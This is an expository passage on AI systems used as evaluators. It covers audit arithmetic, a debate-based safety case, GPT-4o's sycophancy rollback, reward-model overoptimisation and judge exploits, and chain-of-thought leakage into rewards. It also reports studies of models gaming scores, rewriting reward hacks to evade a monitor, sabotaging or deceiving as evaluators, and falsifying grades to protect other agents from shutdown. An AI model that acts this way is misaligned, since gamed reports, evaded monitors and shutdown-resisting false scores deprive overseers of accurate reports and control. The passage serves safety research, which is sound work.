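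The cost of waiting for an audit to find an error grows with the stakes. If people audit 1% of the evaluator's decisions, the first error they find is, on average, the hundredth it makes. If each error costs $10, the organisation loses about $1,000 before it learns of the fault, which is probably acceptable. If each costs $20 million, it loses about $2 billion.

These figures hold only if the auditors recognise every error they look at. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one of 300 errors falls from 95% to 78%. Finding one still leaves 299 in place, so someone has to search the records for similar cases.

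An organisation that concentrates its audits on high-stakes decisions should still check a random sample of the ones it considers low-stakes, in case it has misclassified a few dangerous cases.

### A safety case that allows for some errors

In a safety case, a developer gives reasons and evidence for believing that a system won't do serious harm where people use it. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. They consider the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

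The sketch relies on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct. A judge, which in the sketch is a model that simulates human judgement, picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. The hope is that each debater will expose flaws that the judge would have missed, so that honesty becomes the best strategy. A developer who relied on the sketch would have to defend four claims:

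1. Training has taught both debaters to play the game well.
2. Debaters who play well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small in use, because the developer runs debates on every answer and action and retrains the system every k steps.
4. A system with this error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim depends on where the agent works. In the sketch, it runs in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and does work that would take people one to two weeks. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developer resets the datacentre. A checker model debates the paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time.

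Buhl and colleagues can't tell which errors their debates will miss, so they assume that every error does as much harm as possible. They then argue that effective sabotage would take at least Z bad actions, and that the agent is unlikely to take that many in one run. They give no value for Z, but the argument depends heavily on it. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and each has an independent 1% chance of being bad. The chance that a run contains enough bad actions for sabotage is less than one in a million if Z is 30, but about 97% if Z is five.

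A scheming agent's errors wouldn't be independent. It could take 30 bad actions in one run out of three and none in the others, and still average a 1% error rate. The limit on errors therefore has to hold within each run. Resetting the datacentre stops one run from building on another, although Buhl and colleagues note that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Nobody yet knows how to show that a model isn't deliberately avoiding winning strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them. Human judges may also make systematic errors, which the simulated judge would copy. In a high-stakes setting, the third and fourth claims both fail, because a few errors could do unacceptable harm before retraining corrected them. As one partial remedy, they suggest running the debates on candidate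 actions before the agent takes any of them, so that the feedback comes before the harm.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI alignment safety cases in general because they tend to justify a system after it has been built and pay too little attention to harm over its whole working life. The debate sketch is less open to this objection than most, since the debates and retraining continue during use. But the sketch depends on the developer continuing both, so Buhl and colleagues recommend regular external verification.

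### A chatbot update that passed its tests

OpenAI relied on later feedback in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automatic evaluations generally looked good and that a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results.

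None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, even though its written rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the rules had an entire section on it. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

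The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The discovery delay was therefore about three days and the correction delay about two, both much shorter than in most of the cases in the previous section.

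Feedback after release worked better than the tests partly because it came from far more people and included complaints that the tests could not record. Ratings of single answers favoured the sycophantic model, since people often like being agreed with in the moment. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

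Restoring the old model could not undo the conversations, or anything users had done on the update's advice, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship. OpenAI says that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Most of their conversations probably did no harm, but the possible loss from a single conversation with a person in crisis had no clear limit, so the first condition for tolerating errors did not hold.

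The rollback also couldn't remove problems that were already in the previous version. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times article carried by The Star, reports that OpenAI's leaders received many puzzling emails in March, before the update. People wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the Times identified nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The count covers ChatGPT in general, so it doesn't measure the effect of the April update.

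OpenAI took much longer to deal with this wider problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* recounts that OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. It retired the model in February 2026, 21 months after the first release. OpenAI cited declining use, but the Wall Street Journal reported that company officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. By June 2026, OpenAI faced at least 18 related lawsuits in a coordinated California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. The allegations are about GPT-4o more broadly, and few concern the April update specifically.

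### Losses too small to notice

Christiano warns that a situation can be very risky even if every decision is low-stakes. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. No AI system could seize power suddenly, but if people couldn't understand what the AI systems were doing, things could still get steadily worse. If each day's decisions destroyed 0.1% of what remained of something valuable, only about 37% of it would be left after 1,000 days.

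Later feedback can correct gradual losses only if it detects them. Suppose an AI reviewer approves thousands of code changes, each of which works but makes the software slightly harder to understand. An auditor who checks any single change will find nothing wrong, but after a few years the company's engineers may be unable to repair the software without AI. To notice the decline, the company would have to measure the cumulative effect of the changes, for example by timing how long its engineers take to fix a fault without AI.

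In his interview with Filan, Christiano said he expects that if alignment fails, the world will "gradually drift off the rails", with humans having less and less idea of what is going on. He compared them to someone very rich on paper who keeps giving instructions but finds that nothing happens and can't work out whom to hold responsible.

He also doubts that people could easily take the work back. By then they might have no other way to do it nearly as efficiently, and the AI systems might control the means of reassigning it. Each decision along the way could have been easy to reverse, even though the delegation as a whole no longer was.

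## When does feedback spread an evaluator's errors instead of correcting them?

Later feedback corrects an AI evaluator only if the evaluator doesn't influence that feedback. A developer who uses the evaluator's verdicts as training rewards loses this safeguard, because training makes the model produce more of whatever the evaluator accepts, including bad answers it accepts by mistake.

### What training does to a low error rate

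Suppose an evaluator passes 1% of bad answers. If a model in training makes 100 independent bad attempts at a task, the chance that the evaluator wrongly passes at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The last section used the same formula for random audits.

The harder the tasks are, the larger the share of rewards that go to bad answers. Suppose the evaluator also passes every good answer. If the model gets 80% of its answers right, about one reward in 400 goes to a bad answer. On tasks that it gets right only 1% of the time, about half of the rewards go to bad answers.

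This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but evaluators often have fixed weaknesses. If a certain phrase gets one bad answer accepted, it will probably work again, so training makes the model use it more often. The evaluator's error rate on the model's new answers can then rise far above 1%, so the rate the developer measured before training no longer applies.

Researchers call this overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. A large reward model stood in for the human raters. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its ratings and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When the language model simply picked the highest-scoring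 of many answers, the large model's score followed

d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers had moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. This score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance.

### Which weaknesses a model finds

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether anyone can predict which weakness a model will exploit. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. Some judges accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers defined the exposure of each such trick as how often the model produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. Each training step had 256 answers, so a trick that appears in 4% of answers and is accepted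 60% of the time would earn about six rewards per step.

The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. In all 12, it first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of them. The model did not learn to exploit the judge in any of the 12 runs on easy problems, which fits the calculation above. When correct answers are rare, a working trick is often the only answer in its group to earn a reward.

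A judge's average accuracy did not predict whether it could be exploited. One judge with an accuracy of 0.979 could be exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems. The model its developers made it from had an accuracy of 0.933 but failed in only one of three runs. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

However, Lyu and colleagues had planted the tricks by mixing them into the model's earlier training examples. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers contained any of them, and runs without planting showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which weakness training will amplify once a model produces the trick often enough, but not how soon that would happen without planting.

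*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes exploits that nobody planted. The researchers trained models to reply as a person would in a conversation, with a small language model as the judge. The models began to write implausibly long replies, repeat earlier turns word for word and use brackets to offer several replies at once. The researchers filtered out some of these exploits and added a reward based on length, but others appeared. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick by rule in four runs, the model exploited a different one each time.

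The dialogue exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that the researchers hadn't used in training. That could be because it was stronger or because the models had never trained against it, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a developer can use such a judge to check whether training has gone wrong, as long as its verdicts aren't used to compute rewards.

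### How eleven wrong rejections became a rule

False rejections can spread too. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. In some runs, the judge accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be correct. It rated "Rome" 96% likely to be correct as the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected the answer.

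The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states that one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered correctly. The judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to answer 98% of the questions about capitals of former states that were not in the training set and that it had previously got right. It still named the capitals of present-day countries.

To check the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections and changed only the 12 verdicts by hand. When all 12 answers were accepted, Llama refused 5% of the former capitals it could name, compared with 90% when all 12 were rejected.

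Random errors stay with individual cases, while an error about a whole category can spread to cases that the evaluator never judged. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After a model was trained on its feedback, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, because the model had memorised wrong answers that the grader accepted. On new questions, the grader still accepted only 35–36%.

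A model trained by another judge also distinguished more sharply between former and present-day states than the judge did. The judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The trained model refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states.

Ordinary monitoring would have missed the problem. Models trained by the strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often. Adding judges didn't help, because they shared the weakness. A majority vote of five judges still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers.

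A simpler reward worked better. It rewarded each model for giving the answer that most of its samples had agreed on before training, and for abstaining where they had disagreed. The models kept about nine in ten of the former capitals. This reward can't correct a mistake that the untrained model makes consistently, but training can't change the reward. The experiments used small models and short factual questions, so the same errors may spread more or less in other kinds of work.

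### Nine AI researchers and one score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, shows what happens when capable AI agents try to raise a score. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The problem stands in for people overseeing AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

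PGR = (student's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, and the student gets 75% right but could have reached 80% with perfect training, the PGR is 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total. Each had a slightly different starting suggestion, a workspace, a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored its ideas. The copies reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

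Some agents gamed the score. On mathematics tasks, one found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it skipped the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On a task that required judging whether code was correct, another ran the code against tests and used the results as its answers. Both methods would have raised the PGR without showing how a weak supervisor can teach a strong model. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

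The remaining methods involved no cheating, but their best results didn't all carry over to other tasks and models. The best method for chat tasks scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea in this trial and suggests that the simple scoring may be responsible for the result. It adds that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given, so a method can fit the test too closely without any cheating.

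The agents worked on a problem with a single objective measure, and the gaming was easy to recognise once people read the methods. Anthropic expects that evaluation could become the main bottleneck in such research, because agents can produce ideas much faster than people can check them.

### From one evaluator to the next

Errors can also spread when later work builds on a flawed metric. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can't directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests. If a substitute is flawed, every method that raises the score looks like progress, and later researchers may build on those methods. PGR could become such a metric. Anthropic suggests that if its agents found much better methods of weak-to-strong supervision, it could use those methods to train agents to evaluate research that is harder to verify.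 A method that scored well only because of a flaw in PGR would then shape the agents that evaluate later research.

Review can increase the share of errors that are hard to catch, because it removes the obvious ones. Suppose a set of research results contains 100 errors that reviewers catch 95% of the time and 100 that they catch 20% of the time. After review, 5 of the first kind and 80 of the second remain. If a developer also trains AI researchers to satisfy the reviewers, the hard-to-catch errors will become more common in new work. This is why Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to make mistakes mostly where human reviewers are least likely to notice them.

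A company can also train a new evaluator directly on an old one's verdicts. Suppose an AI code reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good changes at random, and all good changes in one unfamiliar programming language. The new reviewer will probably average out most of the random errors but learn to reject changes in that language. The two reviewers will then agree on those changes, and the company may take their agreement as confirmation that the rejections are correct. Yue and Vance's results suggest that the new reviewer could be stricter than the old one.

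Sometimes the evaluator and the model in training are nearly the same system. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the company asked an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview to score the model's own training environments from 0 to 100 for whether they might encourage it to seek power. No environment scored above 18, and people reviewed every one that scored above 5 and found nothing concerning. But if the model had wrongly scored a harmful environment at 5 or below, people would not have reviewed it.

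### When people adapt to the verdicts

An evaluator's verdicts can also change the people or work it judges next. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that alter what they predict.

Suppose an AI evaluator marks down reports that are shorter than last year's average. Writers respond by aiming for 500 words plus 0.8 times that average. If the average starts at 1,000 words, it rises to 1,300 the next year and 1,540 the year after, and eventually levels off at 2,500. Retraining keeps the evaluator accurate about what a typical report looks like, so tests on recent reports show nothing wrong. But the reports are two and a half times as long, and nobody has shown that they are better. If the writers multiplied the average by 1.1 instead of 0.8, the reports would keep getting longer.

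Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a model if the population reacts weakly enough to the model and the loss has a suitable shape. They call this model performatively stable, meaning it is the best one for the population it has produced. A different model might have produced a better population, but retraining on current data won't lead to that model. To find out whether a different model would do better, the company would have to try a different rule on some of the writers, or compare the reports with something the evaluator doesn't affect, such as whether readers can act on them.

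### Graders that could see the model's reasoning

A fault in a training grader can also damage the evidence that other evaluators use. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought, which developers monitor for signs of bad behaviour. If rewards depend on the chain of thought, a model may learn to leave out incriminating reasoning without changing its behaviour.

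In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected only graphical computer use tasks, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It had also affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the error was at least two months old when it was disclosed.

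Anthropic doesn't know how much the exposure changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but it considers it plausible that the exposure affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, models try to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. With long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Mythos Preview is also more capable in general, so the exposure may not have caused the increase.

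Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for letting this kind of error happen more than once. An earlier, separate error exposed the chain of thought in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, estimates that checking 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger fault. The formula for random audits supports this estimate. It gives auditors who know what to look for a 99.98% chance of finding a fault that affects 8% of episodes in a sample of that size. For a fault that affects 0.01% of episodes, the chance is only 1%, and they would need about 30,000 samples to raise it to 95%.

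Redwood Research therefore also suggests an automatic test that changes only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up, though it admits it is guessing about how Anthropic works internally. It notes that Anthropic's risk assessment didn't rely much on reading the chain of thought. It also doubts that these accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's.

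The problem seems to have continued. According to a news item carried by Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic's August 2026 report estimated that the chain of thought had leaked into reward calculations in at least 2.7% of episodes for its later models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. New controls are meant to bring the figure below 0.1%. Anthropic released both models in June, two months after the first disclosure, though some of their training may have preceded that disclosure.

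### How much can a developer undo?

Once training has changed a model, deleting the wrong verdicts has no effect on it. A developer can go back to a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model from earlier in training, but must then repeat everything that came after it. If a developer discovers a faulty grader on the last day of a 100-day run, they have to repeat five days if the fault began on day 95, but almost the whole run if it began on day 5. The small Opus 4.6 error would have required relatively little retraining to reverse because it came mostly near the end. When a fault affects episodes throughout a run, no late checkpoint is free of it.

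Rolling back a faulty model doesn't repair other models that have already learned from it. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from the transcripts of even earlier models. Anthropic says this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. It also says that training on a model's outputs often passes on its tendencies. Redwood warns that later models could partly inherit any habit earlier models had of hiding their reasoning.

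Suppose three generations of models each take four months to train, and the developer finds a fault in the first after finishing the third. Removing the fault by retraining would take a year, because each model needs clean transcripts from the one before. That delay gives the developer a reason to try something faster, such as filtering the transcripts or adding training that corrects the behaviour.

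After early versions of Mythos Preview behaved badly in internal use, for example by gaining access they shouldn't have had, Anthropic added training environments that penalise such behaviour. Corrections like this can be slow when the cause is unclear. Anthropic took several months to develop its remedy for an earlier problem, in which models resorted to blackmail in tests.

Some damage is easier to repair than it looks. When Yue and Vance prevented Llama from outputting "I don't know", it correctly named about 94% of the capitals it had previously refused to name. The knowledge was still in the model, so a developer could probably fix the problem without starting again, but would first have to notice that the model had stopped answering one category of questions.

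### A signal that the verdicts don't shape

A feedback loop can correct an evaluator if it includes evidence that neither the evaluator's verdicts nor the model being trained can alter. Without such evidence, the loop can only make the model and the evaluator agree more closely, whether or not they are right.

Anthropic tries to preserve some independent evidence by keeping its monitors and alignment audits out of training. When one of them reveals a problem, the company builds a separate small test that recreates it and develops a fix using a third set of data. It can then still use the monitors to check whether the fix worked in general.

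Anthropic's tests show why it matters to keep a monitor separate from training. A key part of its training monitor detected about 90% of a set of known reward hacks, which are ways of earning reward without doing the task properly. One hack it didn't reliably detect was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader model accepted it. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite some of the detectable hacks to make them harder to notice. None escaped serious attention when the model had one attempt, but about 40% did when it had up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers the 50-attempt test unrealistically severe because it doesn't train against the monitor, but the result shows how much less reliable a check can become once a model optimises against it.

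People can also make a check less reliable without training on it. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a bad model and releases whichever one passes a final test. If each version has an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors influence training indirectly, because its staff act on the monitors' findings. A developer can limit the number of attempts, or reserve another test for the version it finally chooses.

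Outcomes in the world are often harder for an evaluator to influence. Faulty software can still crash after a code reviewer approves it, and a tumour can still grow after a radiologist misses it, which can reveal the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research has no equally safe way to correct errors, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone discovers the error.

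## What changes if the AI evaluator may be misaligned?

The errors discussed so far have been accidental, even when training later multiplied them. A misaligned evaluator pursues its own aims and may give wrong verdicts on purpose. These deliberate errors occur where they serve those aims, rather than mainly on hard cases as accidental errors tend to, so the evaluator's average accuracy is a poor guide to the harm they will do.

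### Ten errors that cost $10,000 or $10 million

Suppose an AI evaluator gives 10,000 verdicts. A wrong verdict would cost $1 million in each of ten critical cases and $10 in each of the others. The evaluator makes ten errors, so its measured accuracy is 99.9% wherever they fall. If they fall at random, each has a one in 1,000 chance of landing on a critical case, and the expected cost is about $10,000. If the evaluator places all ten on the critical cases, the cost is $10 million.

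With m errors, the two costs are

random errors: m × average loss

worst-placed errors: L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ

where L₁ is the largest loss that any verdict could cause, L₂ the next largest, and so on. Better accuracy doesn't fix the problem. An evaluator that made one error instead of ten would have an accuracy of 99.99%, but that one error could still cost $1 million.

Honest errors aren't quite random, because costly cases are often hard. If the critical cases were 20 times as likely as the others to confuse the evaluator, ten honest errors would cost about $200,000 on average. That is much more than the $10,000 expected if errors were random, but still a fiftieth of what deliberate errors could cost.

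Ordinary testing would probably miss the difference. By the rule of three, 3,000 test cases without an error show that the error rate is below one in 1,000, but a random sample of 3,000 of these cases would include only about three critical ones. A company could test the evaluator on critical cases alone. This would work well for an honest evaluator, but a misaligned one that recognised the test could answer correctly.

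### What happens to the safeguards

An escalation threshold relies on the evaluator's own report of how sure it is. If a review costs $20 and a wrong verdict could cost $1 million, the verdict should stand without review only if the evaluator is more than 99.998% sure. A misaligned evaluator can claim to be that sure. Checking its calibration may not help either. If it reports 99.9% confidence every time and is wrong in ten cases out of 10,000, it is perfectly calibrated no matter which ten cases it gets wrong.

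A misaligned evaluator can delay or avoid discovery by choosing mistakes that nobody will trace, such as rejecting a good applicant whom the employer will never see at work. Even if a company notices 90% of its evaluator's accidental errors within a day, it may miss most of the deliberate ones. Carlsmith points out that a saboteur can try to avoid detection long after the task is over, whereas a model that games its score only needs to fool the grader at the time.

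Later feedback corrects an evaluator only after it has erred. If the evaluator judges honestly until the one decision that matters, there is nothing to correct beforehand, and correction afterwards may come too late. A small random audit would probably miss that decision.

### Which delegations survive

People can still delegate an evaluation to an AI that may be misaligned if its errors would do little harm and could be recovered from, even where they matter most. Christiano's low-stakes setting meets this condition because it limits the loss from any decision, whatever the reason for the error.

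Some AI code review meets this test. If an administrator lets Copilot approve only changes to help pages, a bad approval can do little more than spoil a page until someone restores it. However, a person or an ordinary program has to set the limit. If the model that assigns Vercel's risk labels were misaligned, it could label a dangerous payments change low-risk and let it skip human review.

A misaligned AI that judges chat answers for training could make its errors add up, even though each verdict matters little. In Yue and Vance's experiment, 12 verdicts out of 750 were enough to make a model refuse most questions in one category. A judge could therefore teach a model a bias of its choice with fewer than 2% of its verdicts. Delegating this judging remains justified only if the developer can find the bias and retrain the model before anyone relies on it for something serious.

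An AI assessor that decides whether a new model is safe to deploy fails the test, because one verdict from it could lead to the release of a dangerous system.

### Checking the work and checking the worker

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines an output itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines how the output came about. For example, to check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can read it and try to follow the claims, or look into its peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it.

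Most real evaluation mixes the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence because he could invent it. A manager's code review may catch an employee's accidental bugs but miss ones the employee is trying to hide, so it is good enough only if the manager has reason to think the employee isn't hiding any.

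Suppose the review catches 95% of accidental serious flaws and 20% of hidden ones. An honest programmer accidentally introduces a serious flaw in 2% of changes, and a saboteur hides one in every change. If the programmer is certainly honest, an approved change has about a 0.1% chance of containing a serious flaw. If there is a 1% chance that the programmer is a saboteur, this rises to about 0.9%. Raising the catch rate for accidental flaws from 95% to 99% would lower that 0.9% only to about 0.8%. Evidence that reduced the chance of the programmer being a saboteur to 0.1% would lower it to about 0.2%.

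AI evaluators are especially hard to check by their output, because the output is often a single word such as "approve". Checking it means judging the case again, which is the work the company wanted to avoid. People therefore rely heavily on evidence about the evaluator, such as its past record.

For AI systems, Carlsmith describes two main sources of such evidence. Researchers can study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. For example, they can train it on physics problems of difficulty 1, test it at difficulty 2, and use the result to predict its performance at difficulty 3. They can also use transparency, which means examining the model's reasoning or internal workings to find out what it is trying to do.

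A scheming model could behave well on the tasks people can check in order to mislead them about the rest. If evidence about the process can't withstand scheming, checks on the output have to be stronger to compensate. Carlsmith therefore thinks using scheming AIs to do safety research would be very dangerous, and that developers should first look for another plan. He is more hopeful about research that people can test by experiment or formal proof. He notes that science has a good record of catching mistakes but has rarely had to withstand much deliberate sabotage.

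### Judges that know what their verdict will cause

A few experiments test whether AI judges change their verdicts when they know the consequences. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) had three AI judges label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The responses ranged from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, and most were based on the safety test sets HarmBench and WildGuard. Each judge saw them once with no mention of consequences and again with each of the three notes in the table, with everything else kept the same.

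The table shows how much each note changed the share of "unsafe" verdicts, in percentage points, averaged over the judges and the types of response:

| What the note said | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Models with low scores will undergo retraining | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| Models with low scores will be shut down permanently | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| Models with high scores will go to millions of users | −2.8 | +0.4 |

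These averages, calculated from the paper's detailed results, come to about 1.6 points of extra leniency overall, less than the 2.2 to 3.5 points its summary gives for the same two sets. The largest change on these sets was in a version of DeepSeek-R1. It labelled 33.1% of subtly harmful HarmBench answers as unsafe without a note, and 23.3% with a note that high scores would lead to wide release. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in this judge's written reasoning, so someone reading it would probably have had no warning.

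The results don't look much like a deliberate attempt to protect other models. Gupta and colleagues expected the threat of permanent shutdown to have the strongest effect, but it had less effect than the threat of retraining. Some of the leniency was also an improvement, because the judges wrongly flagged fewer harmless HarmBench answers. Chance may explain part of the rest. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the test unchanged. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts.

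Gupta and colleagues tested only older models with public weights. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested eight stronger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in scenarios that put another AI agent at risk of shutdown. In one scenario, the model had to score the other agent's work. According to a supplement, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, the scenario included a company policy document under which agents scoring below a threshold, such as 80, would be shut down. The work was poor enough that an honest score would lead to shutdown. The model also had a record of how well the two had worked together before.

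All eight models acted to protect the other agent in some scenarios, sometimes by deliberately introducing errors into their answers. They did this more for agents that had been cooperative. Rates reached 99%, but that figure covers several kinds of behaviour, not just false scores. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt didn't mention protecting other agents. Fortune also reports that some models graded more honestly when they thought people were watching, so a test that a model recognises may not show how it would behave in use.

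A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. Gemini 3 Flash's results differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested this way, the human received about as much protection as the AI agent. This suggests that the models were reluctant to harm whoever they were grading, rather than loyal to other AIs.

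Even if an evaluator gives false scores out of kindness, the errors occur in the worst place, where an honest score would have serious consequences. Some Claude models instead refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. Refusal also disrupts oversight, but people learn of it immediately.

The consequences of a model's judgement can also affect that judgement when it isn't about another AI. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for an accurate answer but mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Most models' estimates moved towards that side. Claude models often claimed that their estimates were unbiased, while Qwen models tended to explain what they were doing.

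A commenter on the forum post about *Value Leakage* objected that the models may just have been giving users the answer they seemed to want. The researchers had tested a version in which the estimate decided whether the user or a friend would choose the charity. The Claude models were still biased, but less so, which suggests that pleasing users explains some of the effect.

### Judges of models like themselves

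A misaligned evaluator might also favour a particular group, such as models from its own developer. In another test from *Value Leakage*, coding agents graded a file of answers that all came from one language model but were labelled with the names of different models. Every agent gave higher scores to answers labelled with the names of more capable models. Claude Code also scored answers labelled as Claude Opus 3, an older Anthropic model, higher than those labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Value Leakage* reports that the biases in its tests were often small.

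Favouritism can be unintentional. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) finds that models judge the same action more leniently when it appears to be their own. The effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer, where leniency does the most damage. The paper argues that even weak models with no hidden plan could therefore make some of the mistakes people fear from scheming monitors.

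Other researchers think that much of the apparent favouritism is measurement error. A judge that can't solve a problem may wrongly accept its own answer, but it might also accept the same wrong answer from another model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared each judge with a baseline that accounts for this. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the measured self-preference fell by an average of 98.76%. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

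*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for text from a judge's own model beyond a general preference for AI-written text. It also cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models' answers. A company therefore has to test the particular judge it plans to use.

Some recent Claude models seem to have only a small bias towards transcripts they believe Claude wrote. According to hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's tests in *Section 4b*, this belief led Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 to raise their scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The smaller Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism. Even a shift of 0.2 points could decide a case close to a pass mark, and a small average doesn't rule out larger errors in the cases that matter.

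### What system cards conclude about sabotage

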